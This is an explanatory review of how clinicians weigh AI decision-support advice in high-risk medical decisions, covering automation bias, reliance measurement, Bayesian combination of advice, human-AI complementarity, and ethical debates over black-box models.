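# Clinicians and AI Advice in High-Risk Medical Decisions

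## What decision support does, and how its advice can be misused

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The advice may be a number (such as the patient's risk of sepsis), a mark on an X-ray, a warning that two drugs interact, or a paragraph recommending a treatment. The clinician reads it, decides what to do, and is responsible for the decision. Hospitals have used such programs for decades, and for much of that time the programs followed rules that people had written. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives its advice from patterns in past data. Large language models (LLMs), which are among the newest, are AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and write recommendations in ordinary language.

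All of these systems are sometimes wrong. A clinician has to follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, usually without knowing which it is. The advice also has to balance benefits against harms in a way that suits the patient. Researchers study how often both requirements are met now and how to design systems that meet them.

Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, divides decision support into tools that sharpen a clinician's own perception and tools that take over part of the work. A monitor that plots a patient's vital signs as a line is a little like a microscope, because the clinician still does the looking. A program that proposes a diagnosis takes over some of the reasoning, and the clinician's job shifts to checking its output. Most of the problems described below involve tools that take over work.

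### When the advice arrives

A risk score condenses a patient's record into a probability. Many scores estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recalculates the score as new vital signs and laboratory results enter the record, and sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen. The alert may reach a doctor who is busy with another patient and has not yet formed a view of this one.

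Image-reading software gives its advice while the clinician is looking at the image. In breast screening, it marks suspicious areas on the mammogram for the radiologist to judge. In colonoscopy, it draws a box around a possible polyp on the live video, so the doctor can steer the instrument back at once for a second look.

An LLM can comment on the patient record at several points during one visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, AI Consult, which the clinic network Penda Health built for its practices in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field (the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs) and moves on, the record system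 sends everything entered so far to the LLM. A green tick appears if the model finds no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still makes the decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later trial of the tool, notes that the officers could accept, modify or disregard its suggestions.

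Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers also tried calling the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. At other hospitals, clinicians still get AI advice only on request. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant in a European university hospital that answers physicians' questions.

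The timing of advice affects how easily clinicians can check it, as well as how convenient it is. Clinicians who have already typed a diagnosis can compare it with the advice and easily see a disagreement, whereas those who see an alert first have no diagnosis of their own to compare it with.

### Automation bias and the errors it produces

The vocabulary for misused advice comes from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center studied what pilots do when cockpit computers detect and diagnose faults for them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 paper from that group by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, has the term "automation bias" in its subtitle. In a related experiment with airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues called the phenomenon "recently documented" and defined it as the errors that arise when people use automated cues as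 a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." More loosely, automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight against other evidence, including one's own correct judgement.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka counted medical diagnostics among the fields then becoming automated.

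Medical research on automation bias began with older software, much of it rule-based, such as programs that interpret electrocardiograms, early detection aids for mammograms, and alerts in electronic prescribing systems. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare and observed that decision support improved overall performance in most studies, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied two kinds of error by giving medical students written cases, each with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of them dangerous for that patient. A faulty version of the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. Prescribing the dangerous drug was an omission error, and withholding the safe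 drug was a commission error. The students made more of both than when they had no alerts. Withholding a drug counts as a commission error here because the labels depend on whether the software gave a false alert or missed one, not on whether the clinician acted.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still defines automation bias in much the same way and cites evidence of it with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnostics. The causes are psychological, and both attention and the effort of checking play a part.

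### Reliance, right and wrong

Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while researchers measure what people do with advice by counting decisions. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes all of these from trust, which is an attitude. A clinician may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or like a system and still overrule it when it errs. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability on the case at hand.

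Clinicians in the same clinics can follow harmful advice and fail to act on sound advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found that harmful LLM suggestions had passed into the final notes. They also found that in most visits, sound guidance had changed nothing in the documentation.

Over-reliance is harder to count than the definitions suggest. Suppose a doctor has already reached the wrong diagnosis, the software proposes the same one, and the doctor keeps it. The usual method counts this as over-reliance, though the advice did not change the answer. A stricter method, which Raees and Papangelis also describe, counts only cases in which the doctor's first answer was right and the advice wrong, or the reverse, so it requires a record of that first answer.

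When clinicians decide whether to follow advice, they don't yet know whether it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore distinguishes reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation has over-relied by the outcome standard, but has behaved well by the strategy standard if the system could be expected to do better than the doctor on such cases. Strategy seems the right standard for judging a person. Outcome grading is still useful for judging the clinician and system together, since patients live with the outcomes.

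### A thousand patients

Sánchez (2026) stresses in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a model's accuracy does not establish the accuracy of the clinicians who use it. Suppose a system answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, for 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. A clinician who sees every answer accepts 850 of the 900 right ones and 60 of the 100 wrong ones. By rejecting the other 40 wrong answers, the clinician reaches the right answer for 890 patients in total, 10 fewer than the system alone.

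| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 850 (final decision right) | 50 (final decision wrong) | 900 |
| System wrong | 60 (final decision wrong) | 40 (final decision right) | 100 |

Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one yields the right one. The final decisions are therefore right for 850 + 40 = 890 patients. Although the clinician caught 40 of the machine's mistakes, always following the machine would have led to the right decision for ten more patients.

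Suppose the system gives *R* right answers, and the clinician rejects *r* of those and *w* of its wrong answers. The system alone is right in *R* cases, and the final decisions are right in *R* − *r* + *w* cases. So the clinician adds accuracy only if *w* is greater than *r*, meaning they reject more wrong answers than right ones.

This gets harder as systems improve, because wrong answers become rarer relative to right ones. At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the clinician has to reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones to come out ahead. The clinician in the example rejected 40% of the wrong answers and 5.6% of the right ones, a ratio of about seven, which shows a real ability to tell good advice from bad but falls short of the ratio needed. At 99% accuracy the ratio would have to exceed ninety-nine. Real participants can fall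 short at much lower accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 study, the AI was right in 75% of trials, but people overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which lowered their accuracy to 63.9%.

This comparison with the system alone does not show that the clinician should step aside. If the clinician in the example would have been right about 820 patients without advice, the advice produced a net gain of 70 correct decisions. Clinician and system together could also be right about more than 900 patients if they err on different patients, a condition called complementarity, and the clinician can tell which of them to believe. The test is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because a clinician can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

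The arithmetic also gives every error equal weight, which is rarely right in medicine. Suppose the 40 mistakes the clinician caught were all missed cases of sepsis, and the 50 right answers the clinician rejected all concerned healthy patients, who then received antibiotics they did not need. The 890 is then the better result if missing a case of sepsis is worse than giving 1.25 needless courses of antibiotics, and most people would say it is far worse.

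### Two senses of alignment

Advice and judgement can be aligned in two senses. The first is that the clinician relies on the system as much as its reliability warrants. The second, usually called value alignment, is that the trade-offs built into the advice match those of the patient and clinician making the decision.

An example of the second sense is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is expected to do more good than harm. If treatment brings a benefit *B* to a patient who has the disease and a harm *H* to one who does not, then at probability *p* treating is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). A patient who thinks the benefit is nine times as large as the harm should accept treatment above 10%. A patient who dreads the side effects, and puts the benefit at four times the harm,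 should accept it only above 20%. If a perfectly calibrated risk score puts both patients at 15%, a system that turns that score into "treat" gives the second patient the wrong advice.

Designers make value judgements whether or not they describe them that way. Penda's team made missing vital signs set off a red alert but set a more lenient threshold for an incomplete medical history, because acting on every such alert would have changed the clinics' note-taking too drastically. The decision looks sensible, and it is also a judgement about what a clinician's time is worth. Nystrom compares the problem to a navigation app that ranks routes by time and distance when the driver wanted the scenic road, and advises hospitals to ask whether a tool's purpose, such as saving money, fits the people whose care it will affect.

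Some questions have no answer key. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which concerns personal and moral advice, distinguishes advisers that recommend what a person would have chosen from advisers that reason from the person's values. A system could do either without the other. The lack of an answer key also makes reliance harder to score. A doctor who rejects an accurate recommendation because the patient weighs the risks differently has done nothing wrong, but an experiment with a fixed answer key will count the rejection as under-reliance.

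### What makes a decision high-risk

The same software can advise on both minor and serious matters, so the risk depends on the decision. A decision is high-risk partly because a mistake could cause serious or irreversible harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted computer readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Some patients then received unnecessary anti-clotting drugs, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

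Time is also a constraint. The median consultation in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues lasted 11 minutes, which had to cover the history, the examination, the plan and any advice from the LLM. Korom and colleagues report that Penda preferred a fast model to slower ones that might have handled hard questions better, because late advice was of little use.

The last part is whether anyone can check the answer before acting on it. Participants in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so they had the correct answer in front of them whenever the two disagreed. Lyell's students could open a standard drug reference with a click. A doctor responding to a sepsis alert has no comparable check, because blood cultures can take a day or more and waiting for them may itself do harm. In breast screening, further tests reveal a false alarm,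 but a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss may go undetected until the woman finds a lump. Screening trials count these interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, months or years after they were missed.

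## Theory: how people weigh advice from a machine

A clinician who cannot check advice before acting on it still has to decide how much weight to give it. Probability theory sets a standard for that decision, but people often fail to meet it. Psychologists have several explanations for this, some of which lead to opposite predictions.

### What a positive output is worth

The standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. When new evidence arrives, the clinician multiplies the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how often such evidence appears in patients with the disease divided by how often it appears in patients without it:

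odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a clinician puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, and software that reads chest X-rays then flags the patient. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia. Its specificity is 80%, so it also flags 20% of patients who don't. The likelihood ratio for a flag is therefore 90/20, or 4.5. Multiplying the clinician's initial odds of 0.43 by 4.5 gives odds of 1.93, or a probability of about 66%. Without the flag, the ratio would be 10/80, and the probability would fall to about 5%.

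The 66% is right if the clinician's 30% came from separate evidence, such as the patient's cough and fever, but too high if the clinician had already looked at the X-ray. The same shadow probably raised the clinician's suspicion and set off the software, so the calculation counts it twice. It should use the ratio for patients whose films look to the clinician the way this one does. In an invented example, the clinician finds the film suspicious in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of patients without it.

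| Clinician's own reading | Software flags, if pneumonia | Software flags, if no pneumonia | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 96% | 48% | 2 |
| Clear | 66% | about 11% | about 6 |
| All films together | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |

With a suspicious film the ratio is only 2, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86 and the probability rises to about 46%. If the treatment threshold is 50%, a clinician who uses 4.5 treats the patient and one who uses 2 does not. The published sensitivity and specificity give only the bottom row, and clinicians rarely have the figures for the other two rows.

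In this example, the flag is worth three times as much when it contradicts the clinician as when it agrees. People tend to give agreement more weight than that ratio justifies. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that confirmation bias may lead a clinician to examine an output less thoroughly if it matches what they already suspect.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how far radiologists depart from Bayes' rule. The 227 participants read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some read the same patient under each condition, at least two weeks apart. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, but seeing its predictions did not improve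 the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that lets people give the two sources unequal weights. In one common form it is:

log(odds after) = *b* × log(odds before) + *a* × log(likelihood ratio)

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. If *a* is larger than *b*, the person over-weights the AI relative to their own information, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. They call the opposite error, where *a* is smaller than *b*, automation neglect. A separate error, signal dependence neglect, is treating the two readings as independent, as the clinician does when using 4.5 where 2 is correct. The model that best fitted the radiologists combined automation neglect with signal dependence neglect.

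Giving good evidence too little weight moves an estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that advice still helps a person whose only error is automation neglect. Ignoring the overlap can move the estimate so far past the right answer that the person would have done better without advice.

The errors can also interact. If a clinician gives the software half its proper weight (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 1) and ignores the overlap, a flag leads the clinician to multiply the odds by the square root of 4.5, about 2.1, whatever the film looks like. On the suspicious film the result is 48%, close to the correct 46%. On a clear film, where the clinician's own estimate in this example is about 3%, a flag should raise the estimate to 18% but raises it only to 7%. The two errors nearly cancel when the software agrees with the clinician, but they compound when it detects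 something the clinician missed.

Advice would never, on average, make someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly less accurate, because they could give useless advice no weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives this formally and shows that advice is worth less to such a person the more expert they are and the more it overlaps with what they already know. So when advice makes clinicians less accurate, the cause is how they combine it with their own judgement.

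### Trust, attention and effort

The most influential account of why people give a machine's advice too much or too little weight concerns trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They describe trust as based on how well the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. A clinician with new software has seen little of its performance, so early trust may depend mostly on its stated purpose.

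Trust can match a system's ability on average and still be wrong in individual cases, so Lee and See add two properties to calibration. Resolution is how sharply trust changes when ability changes, and specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If software reads adults' films well and infants' films badly, a doctor who trusts it moderately on both will over-rely on it for infants and under-rely on it for adults.

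In Lee and See's model, trust and use affect each other. People who distrust a system don't use it and so get few chances to see it work, while people who trust it check it less and may miss its faults, so their trust keeps growing. After a fault, trust falls over a period, then recovers gradually if the fault was temporary. In one set of experiments that Lee and See review, an equation with this kind of delay explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. People also tend to take manual control when they have more confidence in themselves than trust in the machine.

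Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single model, centred on attention, for automation bias and complacency, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that normally works. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The experiments in Lee and See's review fit this account. People monitoring reliable automation alongside other work were poor at detecting its failures, whereas people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same result with experienced pilots, and again when faults were infrequent. The model predicts that a doctor who catches an error in the advice on a quiet afternoon will miss the same error on a busy night, because they will not have looked at the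 laboratory result that contradicts the advice.

Checking also takes mental effort. Sánchez notes that working memory holds about four items, which limits how many diagnoses a clinician can weigh under time pressure, and a ready-made answer spares the clinician that work. AHRQ points out that hospitals often buy AI tools to lighten clinicians' mental load, but clinicians may lighten it by reviewing the output less carefully. Effort can also reduce reliance. When Penda's clinicians had to press a button to get advice, they often went without it. The prediction is that busy people do whatever takes the least effort, so they accept an answer that is already on the screen and ignore one that takes work to reach.

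### First answers and visible mistakes

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later estimates towards it. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not matter, because multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. Clinicians who reach different conclusions depending on whether they see the advice before or after the patient's record are therefore departing from the rule, and experiments can detect this by varying the order. A doctor's own diagnosis can also be the anchor, and the doctor may cling to it when good advice arrives.

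Sánchez describes two ways clinicians might use a system's output. In one, the output anchors their judgement, and they settle any disagreement by deferring to it. In the other, they form hypotheses first, treat the output as one item of evidence, and investigate disagreements. He presents these as the ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed clinicians of either type. He also reviews research in which gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and in which training aimed only at removing biases has had inconsistent results. Some clinicians accept a wrong answer because they don't know enough to see that it is wrong, and slowing down won't help them.

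Algorithm aversion works in the other direction, with people abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it errs less often than they do. Agarwal and colleagues liken the radiologists' under-weighting of AI predictions to algorithm aversion, though under-weighting can have other causes. Lee and See reviewed similar behaviour before the term was current. People who expected automation to be perfect sometimes stopped using it when they found it wasn't, and trust tended to follow a system's worst behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because users can learn to correct for a constant one.

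People's confidence in their own knowledge affects how they respond to a machine's mistakes. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more in a city the drivers knew than in an unfamiliar one. If the same holds in medicine, a specialist will give up on a faulty system sooner than a generalist. That could be the right response if the specialist does better alone, but otherwise it could harm patients.

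### When clinician and system err on different patients

The scope for complementarity depends on how far the clinician's errors overlap with the system's. Return to the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, with a system that is right about 900 of them and a clinician who would have been right about 820 without advice. Let *B* be the number of patients that both get wrong. At least one of them is right about everyone else, so the best possible joint result is 1,000 − *B*. If all 100 of the system's errors fall among the clinician's 180, *B* is 100 and the two together cannot beat the system's 900. If the errors are independent, *B* is 18 (10% of 180), and the ceiling rises to 982. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this overlap as a covariance:

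excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(system wrong) × P(clinician wrong)

This difference is zero if the errors are independent. It is 10% minus 1.8%, or 8.2 percentage points, if they overlap completely. A negative value means the two tend to fail on different patients, which is what a designer wants.

To reach the ceiling, a clinician must know whom to believe whenever they and the system disagree. With independent errors, they disagree about 244 patients, and the system is right about 162 of those. A clinician who knows only the two accuracy rates does best by always siding with the system, which gives the same 900 correct answers as the system alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed rule based only on the two accuracies usually cannot beat the more accurate of the two. To do better, the clinician needs a clue about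 the particular patient, such as a blurred film or a history that the system never received.

Agarwal and colleagues found evidence that such clues exist. Clinical history, which their AI did not use, made the radiologists more accurate. But the radiologists combined it poorly with the AI's advice, so the best arrangement in the study's calculations gave most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Few cases went to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more would have if the radiologists had combined the information correctly.

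Advice can also reduce complementarity without changing the clinician's overall accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* therefore recommends measuring human accuracy separately on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. If the clinician's errors are independent of the system's, the clinician in the example is right on about 82% of cases in each group. Suppose that after some months with the system, the clinician is right on 86% of the cases it gets right and 46% of the cases it gets wrong. Overall accuracy is still 82% (0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 46), so an audit that measured only overall accuracy would miss the change. But the clinician is now right on only 46 of the 100 cases the system gets wrong, down from 82.

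It is uncertain how often real human-AI pairs have the right pattern of errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models did not naturally meet its conditions on several forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting the models to err differently from people had little effect. Medicine may be more favourable, because a clinician can examine the patient and learn things that aren't in any dataset.

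### Supervising a system that is rarely wrong

As a system improves, the clinician who supervises it gets less practice at finding errors. If a doctor uses a system for 100 patients a week, it makes ten errors a week at 90% accuracy, one a week at 99%, and an average of one every ten weeks at 99.9%. The doctor learns of even fewer, because some errors are never discovered. In breast screening, the errors that are discovered are mostly false alarms, so the software seems to miss fewer cancers than it does.

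Even a good instinct for errors becomes less useful as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose a doctor feels that something is off in 80% of cases where the system is wrong and in 5% of cases where it is right. If the system is 90% accurate, then among 1,000 patients the doctor will doubt 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so the doubt is justified 64% of the time. If the system is 99% accurate, the doctor will doubt 8 wrong answers and roughly 50 right ones, so the doubt is justified only 14% of the time. It is still a reason to check, but about six checks in seven will find no error, and a busy doctor may stop checking.

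This doctor may not be behaving badly. Lee and See mention the argument that occasional monitoring can be the best policy, because it balances the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. If each check takes the same effort and errors become a tenth as common, an error has to do ten times as much harm before checking every case is worthwhile. On this view, some of what researchers call complacency is a sensible use of time. But this doesn't help a hospital that relies on the doctor to catch the remaining errors, and in high-risk decisions the harm may well be large enough to justify the checks.

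One remedy from flight-simulator research is to hand the task back to the person occasionally. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants monitored engine displays with automated help while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces both the decline in monitoring and this recovery in a computer simulation built from simple connected units. A clinic could apply the idea by withholding the software's reading on some cases until the clinician has recorded their own. This might also help preserve the unaided skill that AHRQ fears clinicians will lose. But some patients would wait longer for advice that is usually right, or go without it.

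### A colleague or a machine

Under Bayes' rule, a radiologist's advice deserves the same weight as the software's if both have the same sensitivity, specificity and overlap with the clinician's own evidence. Colleagues who look at the same X-ray also share evidence, so their agreement can be less informative than it seems.

Human and machine advisers differ in how well a clinician can judge them on a given case. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, argues that calling clinicians and AI a team is misleading, because human teams rely on a shared understanding. Experienced clinicians attend to a few medically relevant cues, whereas a model may use any feature that correlates with the diagnosis in its training data, even one with no clinical meaning, so its errors are hard to anticipate. A machine that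 reasons differently from a clinician is more likely to err on different patients, which complementarity requires, but the clinician is less likely to recognise those errors.

People also behave somewhat differently towards machines than towards other people. In an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which Lee and See review, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller. Some participants thought this controller was another human operator. Trust fell quickly in both groups when performance declined. But trust was a stronger predictor of delegation when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, delegation also depended on how they thought others saw them. Lee and See suggest that people may feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but share responsibility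 when they work with a person. In another study they cite, people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, although they said they preferred the automated ones.

These findings count against the idea that people simply defer more to machines than to people. A count of commission errors cannot by itself establish that idea or show that clinicians give the machine too much weight, because anyone who gives an imperfect adviser any weight will sometimes make mistakes by following its advice, even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but their estimates still moved towards it, so it could mislead them on some cases.

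Much of what is called automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a source with a good record. Omission errors are more likely to be specific to automation. When a system monitors every patient, clinicians may take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, which few doctors would infer from a colleague's silence. Still, a similar lapse can happen without automation, since a radiologist who knows that someone else will also read the mammogram may look less carefully.

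### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict after a clinician sees the system make a mistake. Lee and See's model predicts that reliance dips, then recovers if the system performs well again. Algorithm aversion predicts a lasting drop, with the clinician rejecting correct as well as incorrect advice. On the attention account, the clinician might check more for a while and so reject more incorrect advice without rejecting more correct advice. Anchoring alone predicts little change. An experiment could test these predictions by showing one conspicuous error partway through a long series of cases, then tracking how often participants accept correct and incorrect advice over the remaining cases. Participants would have to keep seeing the advice after they lost trust in it, or they could not discover that it had improved.

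A second test is whether clinicians accept more errors when they are busy, as the attention and effort accounts predict. Anchoring should also affect clinicians who have plenty of time. Records of what clinicians look at would help separate these explanations. If a doctor follows wrong advice without opening the test result that contradicts it, attention or effort is the likely cause. If the doctor reads the result but gives it too little weight, anchoring or excessive trust is more plausible. To tell those two apart, a researcher could give different groups the same advice but state a different accuracy for the system. Clinicians acting on trust should give less weight to a system described as 60% accurate than to one described as 95% accurate, while anchoring alone would have the same effect in both cases.

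In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants work with automation that functioned correctly many times and then failed for the first time, either by giving incorrect advice or by giving none. This design bears on whether the errors people make after wrong advice and after missing advice have a common cause. If divided attention explains both kinds of error, adding a second task should make both worse. If incorrect advice misleads people mainly by anchoring their judgment, the second task should mainly increase errors after missing advice.

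The rarity of errors is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. A participant who reads 50 cases with a 99% accurate system will see, on average, half an error, which is too few to study. Researchers therefore plant errors much more often than a good system would make them, and participants who notice may become more watchful than they would be at work. Such experiments will understate how many errors clinicians miss in practice if the attention account is right, and will exaggerate how much good advice clinicians reject if aversion has the stronger effect.

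## Ethical arguments: who should decide, and who answers for the decision

Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether clinicians ought to follow a machine's advice and who is to blame if that advice is wrong. Psychology can predict what clinicians will do with the advice, but these questions are ethical. An invented case makes the different answers easier to compare.

A 68-year-old woman has spent twelve days on a ventilator with severe pneumonia, too heavily sedated to speak for herself. Software in the intensive care unit estimates that she has a 9% chance of leaving hospital alive and recommends that the team consider withdrawing the ventilator and keeping her comfortable. Her doctor had put the chance at about 30% and planned to continue treatment. If the team withdraws the ventilator, she will almost certainly die within hours, and nobody will learn whether she could have survived.

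### Must a clinician understand the advice?

Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning nobody can follow how they get from a patient's data to an output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two views on when a clinician may use one. On the Explanation View, the clinician must have an explanation of why the model produced this particular output. On the Validation View, the model need only have passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. The views conflict when a model has passed every test but nobody can explain it.

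The philosopher Alex John London argues for accuracy over explanation. His argument, which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out and attack in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Less accurate predictions put patients' health at risk.
2. An interpretable model, one whose workings a person can follow, is often less accurate than a black box.
3. Medicine already accepts treatments that work for unknown reasons.
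4. So doctors should not prefer the interpretable model unless it brings patients some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies mood.

Hatherley and colleagues would allow black boxes, but they argue that an accurate model helps patients only through what clinicians do with it, and that people are more inclined to reject an algorithm they find opaque. Suppose doctors alone are right for 80% of patients, a black box for 92% and an interpretable model for 88%. If doctors follow the black box for half their patients, chosen without regard to who is right, they will be right for 86% of patients. If they follow the interpretable model for nine patients in ten, chosen the same way,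 they will be right for about 87%.

A Danish trial shows that accurate AI advice does not always improve people's decisions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a black-box model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have contributed, but notes that no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons. The model also gave many false alarms, which could have made dispatchers wary of its alerts.

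London could accept all of this. His conclusion allows for a less accurate model if it has offsetting benefits, and getting doctors to use the model properly would be one. The remaining dispute is largely about how much accuracy interpretable models lose and how much they improve doctors' use of the advice. The loss of accuracy may be small. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, argues that simple models often match complex ones on structured data with naturally meaningful features. Much of an intensive care record is data of this kind, such as blood pressures and laboratory values.

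Another way to avoid the trade-off is to keep the black box and add a second program that explains its outputs afterwards, for instance with a heat map of the areas of a scan that mattered most. A heat map doesn't show what mattered about those areas, and Holm reports the worry that clinicians will assume it was whatever they themselves find significant. The explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its output. Hildt describes a study of three networks that classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82%. The same explanation method picked out partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have relied on different regions, or the method may have approximated them badly, and a doctor looking at the picture couldn't tell which.

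Holm replies that simplified models can still explain, as the ideal gas law helps people understand real gases even though it describes them inaccurately. But his main argument for explanations is that many medical decisions require doctor and patient to deliberate together, so the doctor must offer reasons the patient can weigh. He borrows an example in which a black-box model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Telling her that the model is usually right gives her a reason to believe the recommendation but little to weigh with her doctor.

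This seems right about what she needs, but giving it to her may not require knowing how the model works. A surgeon who could tell her how women with similar tumours fared after each operation would be giving her reasons, even if nobody knew how the model ranked the options.

In the intensive care case, the doctor most needs to know where the 9% came from. Suppose the hospital's records contain 100 earlier patients like this woman. Doctors withdrew treatment from 70 of them, who all died, and continued it for 30, of whom 9 survived. A model trained on these records will predict 9% survival, and a test against similar records will confirm the figure. Among patients whose treatment continued, though, 30% survived. The woman's chance of survival if her treatment continues depends on how the doctors chose, which the records can't show. It is 30% if their choices had nothing to do with prognosis,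 and 9% if they withdrew treatment only from patients who would have died anyway.

This problem would not show up in a validation study that compared predictions with recorded deaths, or in a heat map or a list of the features that drove the score. A drug trial would deal with it by assigning treatment at random, but hospitals will not withdraw ventilators at random. The Validation View therefore requires evidence that this software is unlikely ever to have.

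### When the doctor and the software disagree

The argument for deferring to the software is that doctors should act on the estimate more likely to be right, which is the software's if it has a better record with similar patients. A doctor might object that clinical decisions are a matter of professional judgement, but *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) rejects the simple form of this objection. It argues that patients may make unreasonable choices about their own lives because the lives are theirs, whereas doctors have professional freedom only because it helps them serve patients, so that freedom can give way when something else serves patients better.

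The paper concludes that a doctor has no right to ignore a system that improves decisions for the patient. But the doctor may depart from its recommendation, and sometimes must, if there are arguments that it is not best for the individual. The doctor therefore needs a reason. The doctor in the example might know that the woman's oxygen levels improved overnight, after the software's last update, or that its training data included many patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. A feeling alone that 9% is too low is a weaker reason, though an experienced doctor's feeling may reflect something real at the bedside. The arithmetic of complementarity also required a clue about the particular patient.

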